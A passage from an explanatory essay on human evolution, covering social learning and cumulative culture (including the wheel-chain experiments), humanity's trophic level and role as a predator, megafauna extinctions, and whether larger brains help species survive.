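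### Selective learning, small improvements and copying the successful

People can learn for themselves when that is easy and copy others when it is hard. A hunter might happen to see ice of a certain colour break up on a windy day after a thaw, and so learn easily what others could find out only at great risk.

A small change to the example above shows the effect. Suppose that learning still costs 0.4 on average, but three people in eight find a clear clue and can learn at a cost of 0.1, while learning would cost the other five 0.58. If everyone had to learn alone, the average payoff would still be 0.6. If they can choose, the three with a clue learn and earn 0.9. The other five copy, which makes the share of copiers 0.625 again, so they earn 0.6 instead of the 0.42 they would get by learning. The average payoff rises to about 0.71, and nobody would do better by switching. In models of this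 kind, the harder a problem is for most people, the more of them copy, even against their own judgement.

Copying also lets improvements build up. A small random change to a fairly good bow will improve it about half the time, whereas a large change will usually ruin it. Animals that can't copy start each generation with only what their genes supply, and any improvement an animal makes dies with it. A bowyer's apprentice starts from the master's best design and can spend a lifetime trying further small changes.

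The kayaks of west Greenland changed in this way after hunters got guns. A hunter could throw a harpoon straight ahead while the kayak was moving, but the kayak veered off course before he could pick up and aim a gun. To correct this, a respected hunter named Jens Reimer fastened a wooden plate to the stern in 1824, in imitation of the rudders on European ships. The plate was noisy and tended to come loose, but younger hunters copied it. Their plates were crude, and they hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment. By accident, this made the plate work as a keel, which kept the kayak straight. Hunters improved it over the next 50 years until it had its modern form.

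People can also improve a tool without understanding why it works, as long as they can tell who is most successful with it and copy them. A young hunter might see that his uncle's bow shoots further than his own, and that it is thicker, tapers less and has a different plait in the sinew. He copies all three features, although only the plait makes the difference. He may then copy another feature from the best hunter in a neighbouring camp, and end up with a better bow than anyone had before.

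People who copy the successful also copy features that have nothing to do with the success, which is why advertisers pay athletes to recommend underwear. Boyd and colleagues accept that people who trust common practice over their own judgement will also adopt some harmful beliefs, provided the harm is not obvious. This tendency can preserve useless rituals as well as good bows.

### Copying without understanding

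The two accounts make different predictions about whether people understand why their techniques work. If the cognitive niche explains most human technology, somebody worked out why each technique is better than the alternatives, and others learned the reason along with the technique. Boyd and colleagues, by contrast, expect that people will often have no idea why a technique works.

Chilli plants make capsaicin, a chemical that deters mammals from eating their fruit. People overcame this fixed defence by learning to like the burning sensation after seeing others enjoy it. In 2021, Lindell Bromham and colleagues compared recipes from 70 cuisines and found little evidence that people use spices more where infection is a greater risk. This casts doubt on Boyd and colleagues' claim that chilli probably also protected the people who ate it from germs in meat.

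Food taboos in Fiji are a stronger case. Several sea animals that Fijians eat contain toxins that are especially dangerous in pregnancy, and local taboos forbid pregnant and breastfeeding women from eating them. The taboos reduce fish poisoning. The women know the same taboos but explain them quite differently, and they appear to have learned them from women with high standing. People clearly pass on the rules through language, but not the reasons for them. Boyd and colleagues also cite ethnographies in which adults discourage children's questions and rarely explain why they do things as they do.

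Experiments with puzzle boxes suggest that children are unusually ready to learn by copying others. In a 2005 study by Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten, young chimpanzees and children aged three and four watched a person use a stick to get a reward out of a box. Some of the person's actions were useless, such as pushing the stick into a hole that led nowhere near the reward. When the box was opaque, the chimpanzees and children couldn't see which actions mattered, and both copied them all. When the box was transparent, the chimpanzees skipped the useless actions, but the children still copied them.

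With the transparent box, the chimpanzees look like the better causal reasoners. Copying every step is wasteful with a simple box, but it makes sense when learning to prepare a poisonous root, where a step that looks pointless may be the one that removes the poison. But the children may not have thought the useless actions did anything. Horner and Whiten suggested that children were more sensitive than chimpanzees to convention. Copying for that reason would still preserve techniques that nobody understands.

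### The wheel experiments

Maxime Derex, Boyd and two colleagues tested whether a technology can improve while its users learn nothing about how it works. Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* describes the experiment. French university students took part in 14 chains of five, with each student representing a generation. Each student had five attempts to make a wheel roll faster down a one-metre sloping track by moving four weights along its spokes. Students could see the previous student's last two settings and the speeds they produced.

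The average speed rose from 123.6 metres an hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth. The maximum was 154, so four rounds of copying had produced nearly three quarters of the possible improvement. After their attempts, the students looked at ten pairs of wheels and said which wheel in each pair would be faster. In both the first and fifth generations, they got about four and a half right on average.

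In another 14 chains, the students also wrote down a theory for the next person, and the wheels improved at about the same rate. A wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the axle and where the wheel's centre of mass lies at the start. Only six of the 56 students who inherited a theory got one that covered both factors. Those who inherited a theory about one factor tended to explore only that factor and to understand the other less well. Derex wonders whether teaching can sometimes hold back innovation for this reason.

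Olivier Morin, a researcher who took no part in the study, pointed out that the students had some understanding of the wheel, even if it was imperfect. They did not move the weights at random, and they avoided settings that would obviously slow the wheel. Their guesses were good enough that copying them could lead to improvements.

A more direct challenge came from a team in Lyon. In *The elephant in the room*, Osiurak and Reynaud had argued that researchers concentrate on social abilities such as imitation and teaching, and overlook technical reasoning, the ability to think about the physical properties of objects. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* describes how the Lyon team repeated the experiment, and mainly criticizes the original test of understanding. Each question had three possible answers: one wheel, the other, or no difference. "No difference" was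 never correct, so a student who expected the three answers to be equally common would choose it about a third of the time and be wrong every time. The Lyon team rebuilt the wheel, removed that option, and added a comparison group who had never used the wheel. In their version, understanding rose along with speed.

A team in Gothenburg then ran the experiment a third time, with 90 people in 18 chains of five (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024, *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*). The wheels again got faster, and scores on the ten-pair test were unrelated to wheel speed. All the participants also wrote theories, which the researchers marked from 0 to 4. The theories improved from the first generation to the fourth, and people with better theories built faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the ten-pair test measures the wrong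 skill, because participants practise building wheels but are tested on comparing pictures of them.

The Gothenburg result makes it hard to say that the participants understood nothing. But each of them had read the previous person's theory, so they inherited some of their better understanding. The theories and the wheels both improved along the chains, and this correlation can't show which caused the other. The task was also artificial. Participants moved the weights through a computer, and at first some did not notice the real wheel in front of them. They didn't have to invent anything, because the researchers had already chosen a wheel with four weights as the device. If technical reasoning matters most in inventing new devices, these experiments would miss its largest effect.

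Boyd still thinks the balance of evidence favours culture. He cites a 2015 computer experiment he ran with Derex, in which people built virtual totem poles and had to make tools to make other tools. In his account, people who could learn from others outdid those who could not, and by a wider margin when the task was more complicated. This would be expected if individual reasoning soon reaches its limits, though the people in the successful groups were reasoning too.

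Evidence from craftsmen falls between the two positions. Researchers interviewed skilled bow-makers among the Hadza, who hunt with bows in Tanzania, and compared their beliefs with what engineers know about bow design. *Cultural evolution* (2021) summarises the result as evidence that sophisticated technology can evolve without complete causal understanding. A bow-maker may understand part of a design and take the rest on trust.

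Understanding why a method works is probably most useful when conditions change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* uses the example of manioc, a root that can contain dangerous amounts of cyanide. People can prepare it safely for generations without knowing the reasons for the traditional steps. But if they move somewhere with different plants or materials, they need to know which steps they can change. This matches the situation in Rogers' model where the environment has just changed and copiers are wrong. Someone then has to learn for themselves instead of copying, which is easier if they already know why the old method worked.

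### Teaching with and without speech

The wheel experiments compare copying with understanding, but reveal little about how much speech helps. Thomas Morgan and colleagues tested this in 2015 by having 184 adults learn to strike sharp flakes from stone, as the makers of Oldowan tools did. The participants learned in chains, each from the person before, under one of five conditions. Some could only examine finished tools, and others could watch someone making them. In the other three conditions, the toolmaker taught the learner. One allowed only simple help, such as adjusting the learner's grip, another also allowed gestures, and the third allowed speech.

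The learners did better on six measures of performance with teaching than without it, and did best with speech. Watching alone gave little or no advantage over examining the tools. Morgan and colleagues suggest that Oldowan tools changed so little for about 700,000 years because their makers had poor ways of passing on the skill. They also suggest that toolmaking favoured the evolution of teaching and language, which is roughly the opposite of Bickerton's order.

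The participants had talked since early childhood, had very little practice in teaching without words, and had only a short time to learn. A young hominin could have spent years watching and practising, as children in many foraging societies still do, and might have needed much less instruction. So the experiment shows that speech makes learning faster for modern adults, but it is weaker evidence that early toolmakers needed speech.

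*Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* reports that for baskets, by contrast, teaching was useful for improvement but not essential, and people could often work out from a finished object how its maker had made it. This takes causal reasoning, and it becomes less likely as objects get more complicated. Most people could work out how to make a simple basket from an example, but very few could work out how to make a sinew-backed bow. This may also explain why the Polar Inuit could not make bows again once they had buried the ones they had.

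### Culture in other animals

In 2011 Boyd and colleagues found no convincing case of another species building up behaviour that its members could not learn alone. Two experiments in 2024 weakened that claim. In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Alice Bridges and colleagues gave bees a box that they could open only by moving one tab out of the way and then pushing another. No untrained bee opened it on its own, even with up to 24 days of access. The researchers trained a few bees by also rewarding the first step, and some untrained bees then learned the whole sequence from them without that extra reward.

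Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues tested 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia. The apes could get peanuts from a machine by holding a drawer open, putting a ball in it and closing it. None managed this in three months. After the researchers trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, 14 others learned the skill.

In both experiments humans supplied the innovation. The animals learned something they had not been able to invent, but did not build on it. Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) also describes some natural cases. When a young leafcutter ant queen leaves to found a colony, she carries some of her mother's fungus, and after millions of years the colonies' fungus differs genetically from wild fungus. Humpback whales' songs change, spread between groups and become more complex.

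These examples differ in kind. The ants pass on a living crop, and much of the change has been in the crop's genes. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science says the animal evidence is still disputed, because the behaviour rarely keeps getting more complex. It adds that researchers have never agreed on a clear definition of cumulative culture, so part of the dispute is about what counts.

Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, accept that other species accumulate culture and can copy accurately. They compared human culture with animal cultures and with two other ways in which parents affect offspring without changing their genes: epigenetic inheritance, in which offspring inherit chemical marks that alter how active a gene is, and parental effects, such as the influence of a mother's condition on her young. They conclude that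 changes in these other systems can accumulate but eventually stop, whereas human culture can keep producing new kinds of things, a property they call open-endedness. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) had already linked the question of what makes human culture distinctive to research on open-ended evolution.

Morgan attributes the difference to how people plan. To make breakfast for his sons, for example, he has to fetch the bowls and pots, combine the ingredients, cook them and serve the food, and each of these goals has its own steps in a fixed order. People can put goals inside other goals almost without limit, while other animals may be unable to imagine such long sequences. A species that can manage only two or three steps will eventually find every useful technique of that length, however accurately it copies them.

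Nobody has yet tested this hypothesis about minds across many species. If it is right, individual cognition plays a larger role than Boyd and colleagues give it. People could preserve and combine techniques by copying successful people, but how complex those techniques could become would depend on how long a plan one person can hold in mind.

Human culture may also have limits. *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* presents a model in which knowledge becomes harder to learn as it accumulates. Each generation has to master what earlier generations knew before it can add anything, so it has less time left to add to it. People can get round this by specialising, so that nobody has to learn everything. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* reports modelling work in which specialisation increases what a population knows, but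 may leave it less able to recover if its numbers fall sharply, because fewer people know how to do any one thing.

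## What changed in the human place in the food web

Foragers with snares, kayaks and poisoned arrows could eat animals that no human could catch unaided. The third step in the argument is the larger claim that such tools moved humans out of the place in the food web that their bodies would have given them. Whether humans seem to have moved depends largely on whether one measures their diet, how often predators eat them, or what happened to their rivals.

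### What people eat

A species' trophic level is one more than the average level of its food. If 80 per cent of a person's diet is plants, at level 1, and 20 per cent is meat from plant-eating animals, at level 2, the person's level is 1 + (0.8 × 1) + (0.2 × 2) = 2.2.

This is very close to the real figure for humanity. In *Eating up the world's food web and the human trophic level*, Bonhommeau, Dubroca and colleagues (2013) used United Nations data on the food supply of 176 countries and found a world median human trophic level of 2.21 for 2009. Pigs and anchoveta, a small fish of the anchovy family, have about the same level. Polar bears and killer whales can reach 5.5.

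National figures ran from 2.04 in Burundi, where plants made up almost 97 per cent of the diet, to 2.57 in Iceland, where half the diet was meat and fish. The world median had risen from 2.15 in 1961, mainly because people in China and India were eating more meat. Without those two countries, it stayed at 2.31. The rise was 3 per cent, but no animal can have a level below 2, and Bonhommeau, Nieblas and colleagues (2014) point out in *Reply to Feeley and Machovina* that the rise is 40 per cent when measured from 2.

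Chimpanzees eat mostly fruit and leaves, with some insects and a little meat, so their trophic level is only slightly above 2. People today are about a fifth of a level above these closest living relatives, judged by diet.

Humans may once have fed higher in the food web than they do now. The proportion of a heavy form of nitrogen in bone rises with each step up a food web, so bones preserve evidence of diet. In Europe, Neanderthals and some of the first modern humans have nitrogen values at least as high as those of wolves and hyenas. Miki Ben-Dor and two colleagues argued in 2021 that humans were specialised meat-eaters for most of the past two million years. Other researchers doubt this, partly because animal bones survive much better than plant remains, and partly because the European samples come from cold places with few edible plants. In 2024 Zineb Moubtahij and colleagues reported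 that foragers at Taforalt in Morocco ate a lot of plants about 15,000 years ago, long before anyone farmed there.

If farming did lower the human trophic level, people became far more numerous while moving down the food web. Eating lower in the web allows the same plant growth to feed more people, because animals burn most of the energy in their food. As a rule of thumb, only about 10 per cent of that energy becomes flesh that something else can eat, though the figure varies between ecosystems from 3 to 20 per cent. At 10 per cent, 100 kilograms of food in the 80/20 diet requires 280 kilograms of plant growth, of which people eat 80 directly and animals eat 200 to produce the 20 kilograms of meat. A diet of only plant-eating animals would require 1,000 kilograms, so the same plant growth could feed more than three times as many people on the mixed diet.

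Trophic level is only a rough guide to how much plant growth a diet uses. Bonhommeau and colleagues compare two eaters, both at level 3.5. One eats a kilogram of food at level 2 and a kilogram at level 3, which together require 110 kilograms of plant growth. The other eats two kilograms at level 2.5, which require only 63. A high level is also not a sign of a country's success. SDSN's *Human Trophic Level* (2026), part of an annual report on progress towards the UN's development goals, gives a long-term target of 2.04, which was Burundi's level in 2009.

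### The dispute over apex predators

The palaeontologist Peter Roopnarine objected that an average of whole diets hides what people do in particular ecosystems. He calculated the human trophic level in two marine food webs from the species people take from them. It was about 4.65 on Caribbean coral reefs and 4.5 in the Benguela system off south-western Africa. He concluded that humans are apex predators in both places.

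Nieblas, Bonhommeau and colleagues (2014), in *Reply to Roopnarine*, accept that a calculation based on catches gives a much higher trophic level for humans. On land people mostly harvest plants and plant-eaters, whereas at sea they take few plants and many fish that eat other animals. But they doubt that this makes fishers apex predators, because predators generally eat what they kill and fishers sell most of their catch. They also point out that ecologists use the term in two ways. Humans may qualify, whatever they eat, if an apex predator is any species without predators of its own, but they don't if it is a species at the highest trophic level that also helps to keep its ecosystem healthy.

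Foragers who lived mainly from the sea fall between these figures. Dunne, Maschner and colleagues (2016), in *The roles and impacts of human hunter-gatherers in North Pacific marine food webs*, reconstructed who ate whom around the Sanak Islands of Alaska, where Aleut people lived for about 7,000 years. Near the shore, the Aleut ate 122 of the 513 kinds of organism, from seaweed to sea lions and salmon sharks. Only the Pacific cod ate more kinds, with 124. Because the Aleut ate from every level of the food web, their level was in the middle of the range, well below the local maximum of 4.94.

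| People | What the figure covers | Trophic level |
|---|---|---|
| Burundi, 2009 | Whole diet | 2.04 |
| World median, 2009 | Whole diet | 2.21 |
| Iceland, 2009 | Whole diet | 2.57 |
| Aleut foragers | Food from the shore between the tides | 2.98 |
| Aleut foragers | Food from nearshore waters | 3.98 |
| Fishers in the Benguela system | Species taken from the sea | 4.5 |
| Fishers on Caribbean reefs | Species taken from the reef | 4.65 |

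Roopnarine's figures are the better guide to what fishing does to a reef. Smithsonian magazine's *Human Fishing Reshaped Caribbean Reef Food Webs, 7,000-Year-Old Exposed Fossilized Reefs Reveal* reports, from a comparison with fossil reefs, that sharks have declined by 75 per cent since those reefs were alive and that small prey fish have doubled in number. But the whole diet is the right measure of whether humans as a species climbed the food web, and it shows only a small rise.

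### Rivals in East Africa

Humans could have displaced other predators without eating much meat themselves. In *Brain expansion in early hominins predicts carnivore extinctions in East Africa* (2020), Faurby, Silvestro and colleagues tested whether hominins began doing this long before *Homo sapiens* existed. They used 279 fossil records of 88 carnivore species that lived in East Africa during the last four million years. Of these species, 79 are now extinct there, including sabre-toothed cats, bears and giant otters.

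They analysed carnivores above and below 21 kilograms separately because large carnivores depend on occasional kills of large prey, while small ones eat many small animals. For each group they estimated the extinction rate, meaning the expected number of extinctions per species per million years. They then tested how well records of temperature, rainfall, water shortage, forest cover and average hominin brain size predicted changes in that rate.

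Almost any two quantities that rise steadily over time will appear to match, so the team also tested models in which the extinction rate changed at certain dates with no cause specified. An explanation was useful only if it performed better than these models.

The extinction rate of large carnivores rose sharply as hominin brains grew and forest was lost. Brain size and forest loss each predicted the rate better than temperature, rainfall or models that included no cause. For small carnivores, a constant extinction rate fitted the fossils as well as any alternative.

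Large carnivores might have died out because hominins became cleverer or because trees disappeared. The fossils could not show which, because brains grew and forests shrank at almost the same time. A straight line based on either trend would account for 87 per cent of the variation in the other (R² = 0.87).

Faurby and colleagues used living carnivores to choose between these explanations. They divided Africa into squares of about 9,000 square kilometres and calculated what share of the carnivore species in each square weighed more than 21 kilograms. The share was lower where human influence on the land was greater and where more rain fell. Temperature made almost no difference. Forest cover had a small effect, negative under one statistical method and positive under the other.

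They then applied the modern relationships to East Africa's past climate and vegetation. If climate and vegetation had been the cause, the share of large species should have stayed nearly constant for four million years, but in the fossil record it fell steadily. For comparison, forests also shrank in North America, where people arrived very late, and the share of large species among carnivores there rose slightly, from 34–37 per cent to 42–43 per cent.

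Four million years ago hominins had no known stone tools and were probably poor hunters of large animals. Faurby and colleagues suggest that they scavenged or stole meat, perhaps using thorny branches to drive predators from a carcass. People in Cameroon have taken kills from lions in modern times. Stealing would hurt large carnivores, which rely on a few big carcasses, but would hardly affect small ones, which finish their prey quickly. Even if each hominin ate little meat, a large enough population could have had this effect. American black bears get most of their calories from plants but are still the most important mammalian predators in some regions.

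The evidence against climate as the main cause is fairly strong, but the evidence for intelligence is weaker. Human influence in Africa today includes farms, roads and guns, so its effect on carnivores is a poor guide to the effect australopiths could have had. The estimated effect also fell by about two thirds when the team accounted for the similarity between neighbouring squares. Brain size may stand in for other things that changed over the same period, such as hominin numbers, tools or the ability to travel long distances. If the effect began four million years ago, it began when hominin brains were under 500 cm³, not much larger than a chimpanzee's.

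Other researchers see less hominin influence in this period. In 2018 Tyler Faith and colleagues showed that Africa's largest plant-eaters began to decline more than four million years ago, and attributed the decline to the spread of grassland. They suggested that sabre-toothed cats disappeared because they lost this prey. Faurby and colleagues reply that chemical and anatomical evidence now shows these cats ate medium-sized animals, as other large carnivores did.

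### The loss of the largest animals

Many more large animals disappeared after *Homo sapiens* spread around the world. In a 2024 review, Jens-Christian Svenning and colleagues counted 57 species of plant-eating mammal that weighed more than a tonne and were alive 50,000 years ago. Only 11 remain today. The losses include mammoths, giant ground sloths and the diprotodon, an Australian relative of the wombat as heavy as a rhinoceros. Scientists have argued since the nineteenth century about whether people or the climate caused these extinctions.

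The main evidence that people were responsible for the losses is that they happened at different times in different places and tended to follow human arrival. Ground sloths survived on Caribbean islands for thousands of years after vanishing from the mainland, then died out after people arrived. New Zealand's moas, giant flightless birds, disappeared within about two centuries of Polynesian settlement around 1300. Earlier ice ages had ended without comparable losses. Africa lost the smallest share of its large mammals, perhaps because they had evolved alongside hominins and learned to avoid them.

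Supporters of the climate explanation answer that the largest losses in North America came during abrupt changes in temperature, and that archaeologists have found clear kill sites for only a few of the extinct species. In 2021 Mathew Stewart and two colleagues used the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period to estimate how North American populations had changed. The estimated numbers of large mammals changed with the climate and showed no relationship with the number of people. One weakness of the method is that the number of remains also depends on how well bones survive and where people have dug.

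Several later studies have strengthened the case that people drove large mammals to extinction. Juraj Bergman and colleagues (2023) used the genomes of 139 living species of large mammal to reconstruct their past population sizes. Most had declined sharply within the last 100,000 years, and the spread of humans explained this better than climate did. In 2024 James Chatters and colleagues analysed the bones of a small child buried in Montana about 12,800 years ago. The chemistry indicated that the child's mother had eaten more mammoth than any other food. Luciano Prates and colleagues (2025) found that extinct large mammals were the main prey at most of the early sites they examined in southern South America. Archaeologists had often thought that people there rarely hunted such animals.

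Hunters could have driven large mammals extinct without killing many at once. These animals breed slowly, so a small excess of deaths over births can wipe out a population. If 100,000 mammoths declined by 2 per cent a year, only about 100 would be left after 340 years. An extinction that fast could easily leave few kill sites, and radiocarbon dates often have errors of a century or more.

The causes may also have worked together. Damien Fordham and colleagues (2022) simulated the woolly mammoth's history and concluded that the warming climate was shrinking its range, but that hunting hastened its extinction by thousands of years in some regions. Most comparisons across continents now find that people were the main cause of the losses worldwide. Researchers disagree most about North America and northern Eurasia, where the climate changed most, and about Australia, where the dates are least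 certain.

Even if people caused them, the extinctions are poor evidence of human power in the sense of the ability to bring about chosen outcomes. Hunters who lived on mammoths had no reason to want them gone. They may have known too little about the whole population to see that it was declining, or had no way to stop other bands from hunting.

Skilled hunters don't always drive their prey extinct. Dunne and colleagues report that every marine species in the Aleut rubbish heaps on Sanak still lives in the surrounding sea. The Aleut changed foods with the season and the weather, leaving the shore for the rivers when the salmon ran, which gave other prey time to recover. In computer simulations, adding a predator with a very broad diet to a food web of about 41 species caused around four extinctions on average. The number rose to about eight if the predator used technology to hunt half or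 more of its prey unusually hard.

### Humans as predators today

Modern people kill or capture a far greater range of animals than any other predator. In *Humanity's diverse predatory niche and its ecological consequences*, Darimont, Cooke and colleagues (2023) found that people kill or capture 14,663 of the 46,755 vertebrate species in records from the International Union for Conservation of Nature, or 31 per cent. Within the ranges of 19 other predators, including the jaguar and the bigeye tuna, humans used about 5 to 300 times as many species as the predator did.

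Darimont and colleagues count every removal of a wild animal as predation, including the capture of live parrots for sale. People eat only 55 per cent of the species they use. On land, they take almost twice as many species for pets as for food. For food alone, humans still use about 4 to 122 times as many species as the other predators do.

Darimont and colleagues attribute this range partly to cognition and cooperation, which allowed people to develop technology that overcomes prey defences. Swimming in schools, for example, protects many fish from most predators but lets a trawler catch thousands at once. Trade matters at least as much. An analysis of about 800,000 kills by subsistence hunters found only 504 prey species, around 3 per cent of the total for humanity. These hunters have the same kind of brain as the owners of a fishing fleet, so intelligence alone can't explain the difference.

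Other animals behave as if humans were unusually dangerous. Zanette, Frizzelle and colleagues hid cameras and loudspeakers at waterholes in and around Kruger National Park for *Fear of the human "super predator" pervades the South African savanna* (2023). When an animal came within about ten metres, it heard people talking calmly in local languages, lions snarling, dogs barking, gunshots or harmless birds, all at the same volume.

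In 4,238 trials with 19 species of mammal, animals were twice as likely to run from recorded human voices as from recorded lions. They also left the water about 40 per cent sooner, a serious loss in the dry season. In 18 of the 19 species, animals either ran more often or left faster when they heard people. Elephants left when they heard people. They ran more often when they heard lions, but they were usually defending themselves, and some attacked the loudspeaker.

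Barking dogs and gunshots frightened the animals no more than lions did, so the animals seem to recognise people themselves as the danger, not just the noise of a hunt. Zanette and colleagues link this fear to the high rate at which humans kill prey, which they attribute partly to dogs and guns. The experiment can't show how much of the danger comes from intelligence and how much from weapons or numbers. Animals have to acquire this fear. When Darwin visited the Galápagos Islands in 1835, where people had only recently settled, the birds were so tame that he pushed a hawk off a branch with the muzzle of his gun.

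If humans had simply replaced the top predator, their hunting should affect an ecosystem in similar ways. Geng, Mammides and colleagues (2026), in *Human hunters are no substitute for vanishing apex predators*, tested this with camera traps at 400 sites in Xishuangbanna, in south-western China. Hunting there is illegal, and many people now hunt for recreation. The team compared 21 sites with armed hunters, 65 with clouded leopards, Asian golden cats or dholes (a species of wild dog), and 150 with neither hunters nor these predators. They chose sites with similar vegetation, terrain and distance from water, roads and plantations.

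The sites with natural predators had 33.0 per cent more species than the hunters' sites and 32.5 per cent more than the sites with no predators, so the last two had almost the same number. Wildlife was also 45 to 50 per cent more abundant at the sites with natural predators. Prey stayed away for up to 2.6 times as long after a hunter had passed as after a natural predator.

Predators go where prey is plentiful, which weakens the comparison. Sites with similar vegetation and terrain may still have started with different numbers of prey, and 21 is a small number of hunters' sites. But differences in prey don't easily explain the long avoidance of hunters, which agrees with the South African results.

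The pattern is similar in the ocean, but on a much larger scale. *The global ocean size spectrum from bacteria to whales* estimates that fishing and whaling have removed about 2.7 billion tonnes of large marine animals. Each year, these animals would have eaten up to 14 billion tonnes of food, while people catch about 0.1 billion tonnes. Humans have removed many of the ocean's top predators without taking over their role in the food web.

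### Farming and the bottom of the food web

Farming increased human influence in a different way from hunting. Farmers replace the plants that would otherwise grow on a piece of land with ones that people or their animals can eat. This gives them control over levels 1 and 2, where the most energy is available. *Ecology of a widespread large omnivore, Homo sapiens, and its impacts on ecosystem processes* (Root‐Bernstein and Ladle, 2019) describes farming as a shift towards more intense relationships with fewer species.

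Ecologists estimate how much plant growth people take by adding what they harvest or burn to what they prevent from growing, for instance by building on land. They express the total as a share of what would grow if people had not changed the land. Fridolin Krausmann and colleagues found in 2013 that this share had risen from 13 per cent in 1910 to 25 per cent in 2005. Katherine Richardson and colleagues put it at about 30 per cent in a 2023 assessment, but they compared it with plant growth before industrialisation, so the two figures are not exactly comparable. According to Bonhommeau and colleagues, growth taken directly for food makes up 35 to 40 per cent of the total. The rest includes timber, fuel and the growth lost through changes in land use.

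People and livestock now also make up most of the mass of mammals. Lior Greenspoon and colleagues estimated in 2023 that wild land mammals weigh about 20 million tonnes and wild marine mammals about 40 million, compared with about 390 million for humans and 630 million for domesticated mammals. Livestock outweigh wild land mammals by roughly 30 to 1, and dogs alone weigh about as much as all wild land mammals. The figures for wild species are uncertain because nobody has good counts for most of them.

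In a 2025 follow-up, the same research group estimated that around 1850 wild mammals, including whales, weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly as much as humans and their domesticated mammals combined. Since then the human and domestic total has grown to about 1,100 million tonnes, while the total mass of wild mammals has fallen by more than half. Fertilisers, machines, medicine and trade changed over that period while human brains did not, which supports the view that accumulated knowledge matters more to human dominance than individual mental ability.

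Mass is not a measure of power, though, since the world's cattle weigh slightly more than its people.

### Which limits loosened

Humans remain part of the food web. They escaped most of their predators and took control of much of the plant growth at its base, but they still depend on that growth and still feed other organisms.

Predation is the limit that has loosened most clearly. Early hominins were prey, and a skull from Swartkrans cave in South Africa has two holes that match the canine teeth of a leopard. Human intelligence alone did not end the danger. Thomas Headland and Harry Greene reported in 2011 that about a quarter of the men in one group of Agta, foragers in the Philippines, had survived python attacks. Lions killed more than 560 people in Tanzania between 1990 and 2004. For most people today, however, the risk of being eaten by a large animal is close to zero, because they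 live in towns or in places where earlier generations killed off the predators.

People have also widened their diet by cooking, soaking, grinding and fermenting foods that their teeth and stomachs could not otherwise handle. Farming has partly reversed this, since rice, wheat and maize now supply more than two fifths of the calories people eat. Reliance on one crop can be disastrous. About a million people died in Ireland after 1845, when a disease destroyed the potatoes the poor depended on and the authorities failed to provide enough other food.

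Local scarcity matters less because people can store and transport food. Paolo D'Odorico and colleagues estimated in 2014 that international trade carried about 23 per cent of the food produced for human consumption. A drought that would have forced a band of foragers to leave or starve may now only raise the price of bread. This protection fails when war or poverty cuts people off from supplies.

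People still depend on photosynthesis, the process by which plants and algae use sunlight to make food, for almost everything they eat. Synthetic nitrogen fertiliser, which helps feed nearly half the world's population, makes crops grow faster but can't replace them. Crops also need soil and water, and farming accounts for about 70 per cent of the fresh water that people withdraw from rivers, lakes and aquifers.

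Disease also remains, and some of the changes that freed people from other limits made it worse. Measles needs a population of several hundred thousand in regular contact to keep circulating, so it could not have persisted among scattered foragers. The malaria parasite eats the contents of human red blood cells, which puts it at about 3.2 by the trophic-level formula, one level above humans. Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year.

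## Whether a large brain helps a species last

Biological success can mean that individuals live long, that there are many of them, or that the species persists. People have escaped most of their predators and taken over much of the world's plant growth, but a safe and numerous species can still die out. Passenger pigeons numbered in the billions in nineteenth-century North America, and the last one died in a zoo in 1914.

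To test whether intelligence brings any of these kinds of success, biologists need a measure that works for hundreds of species. Most use brain size relative to body size. Smaers, Rothman and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of mammalian brain size*, warn that this measure relies on untested assumptions about how brains and bodies evolve together. For example, if a species evolves a smaller body, its relative brain size goes up even if its brain stays the same. Results for birds and weasels are also only indirect evidence about humans, who can plan and talk.

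### Survival of individuals

According to the cognitive buffer hypothesis, animals with large brains can change their behaviour when food runs short or a new predator appears, and so die less often. Sol, Székely and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Big-brained birds survive better in nature*, using adult death rates from 303 wild populations of 224 bird species. After allowing for differences between regions and the similarity of related species, they found that birds with larger brains for their size had lower death rates.

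Harvard University's *Big brains better for birds* (2007) gives some extreme cases. Some cockatoos have brains three to four times as heavy as those of willow ptarmigan and spruce grouse of about the same body weight. Between 6 and 12 per cent of cockatoos die each year, compared with about 35 per cent of the ptarmigan and 50 per cent of the grouse. At a rate of 10 per cent, 35 out of 100 adult cockatoos would still be alive after ten years, compared with one ptarmigan and probably no grouse. Brain size can't explain the whole gap, though, because these birds differ in many other ways. Grouse and ptarmigan nest on the ground, for example, and people hunt them. Large samples give better evidence. Minias and Podlaszczuk found that larger-brained birds had longer maximum lifespans across 384 species in *Longevity is associated with relative brain size in birds* (2017).

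Species with high death rates are as likely to persist as those with low ones if they breed fast enough to make up for their losses. Sol gives ducks and partridges as examples of fast breeders in UABDivulga's *The size of birds' brains is key for their survival* (2007). A population that loses 10 per cent of its adults each year can last indefinitely if it gains ten new adults for every hundred, and one that loses half can do so if it gains fifty.

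### Abundance

Clever animals might find more food in the same area and so live at higher densities. But a large brain needs a lot of energy, which could mean that the same area supports fewer animals. González-Suárez, Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues (2021), in *The role of brain size on mammalian population densities*, tested these possibilities in 656 species of land mammal, leaving out bats. They found that species with larger brains lived at lower densities, after accounting for body mass and diet.

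*Survival of the thickest* (2020) compares the Barbary macaque with the siamang, a kind of gibbon. Both weigh about 11 kilograms and have the same diet. The macaque has a 95-gram brain and lives at about 36 animals per square kilometre, while the siamang has a 123-gram brain and lives at 14. The link between larger brains and lower population density was clear among primates and carnivores but uncertain in rodents, hoofed mammals and marsupials. The energy a larger brain needs may not be the only reason. González-Suárez and colleagues suggest that larger-brained animals may live in more cooperative groups, which can defend more land than they need for food.

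Humans are now an enormous exception, but they weren't for most of their history. Foragers usually live at densities well below one person per square kilometre, and the human population rose steeply only after farming began, with no increase in brain size.

### Extinction risk

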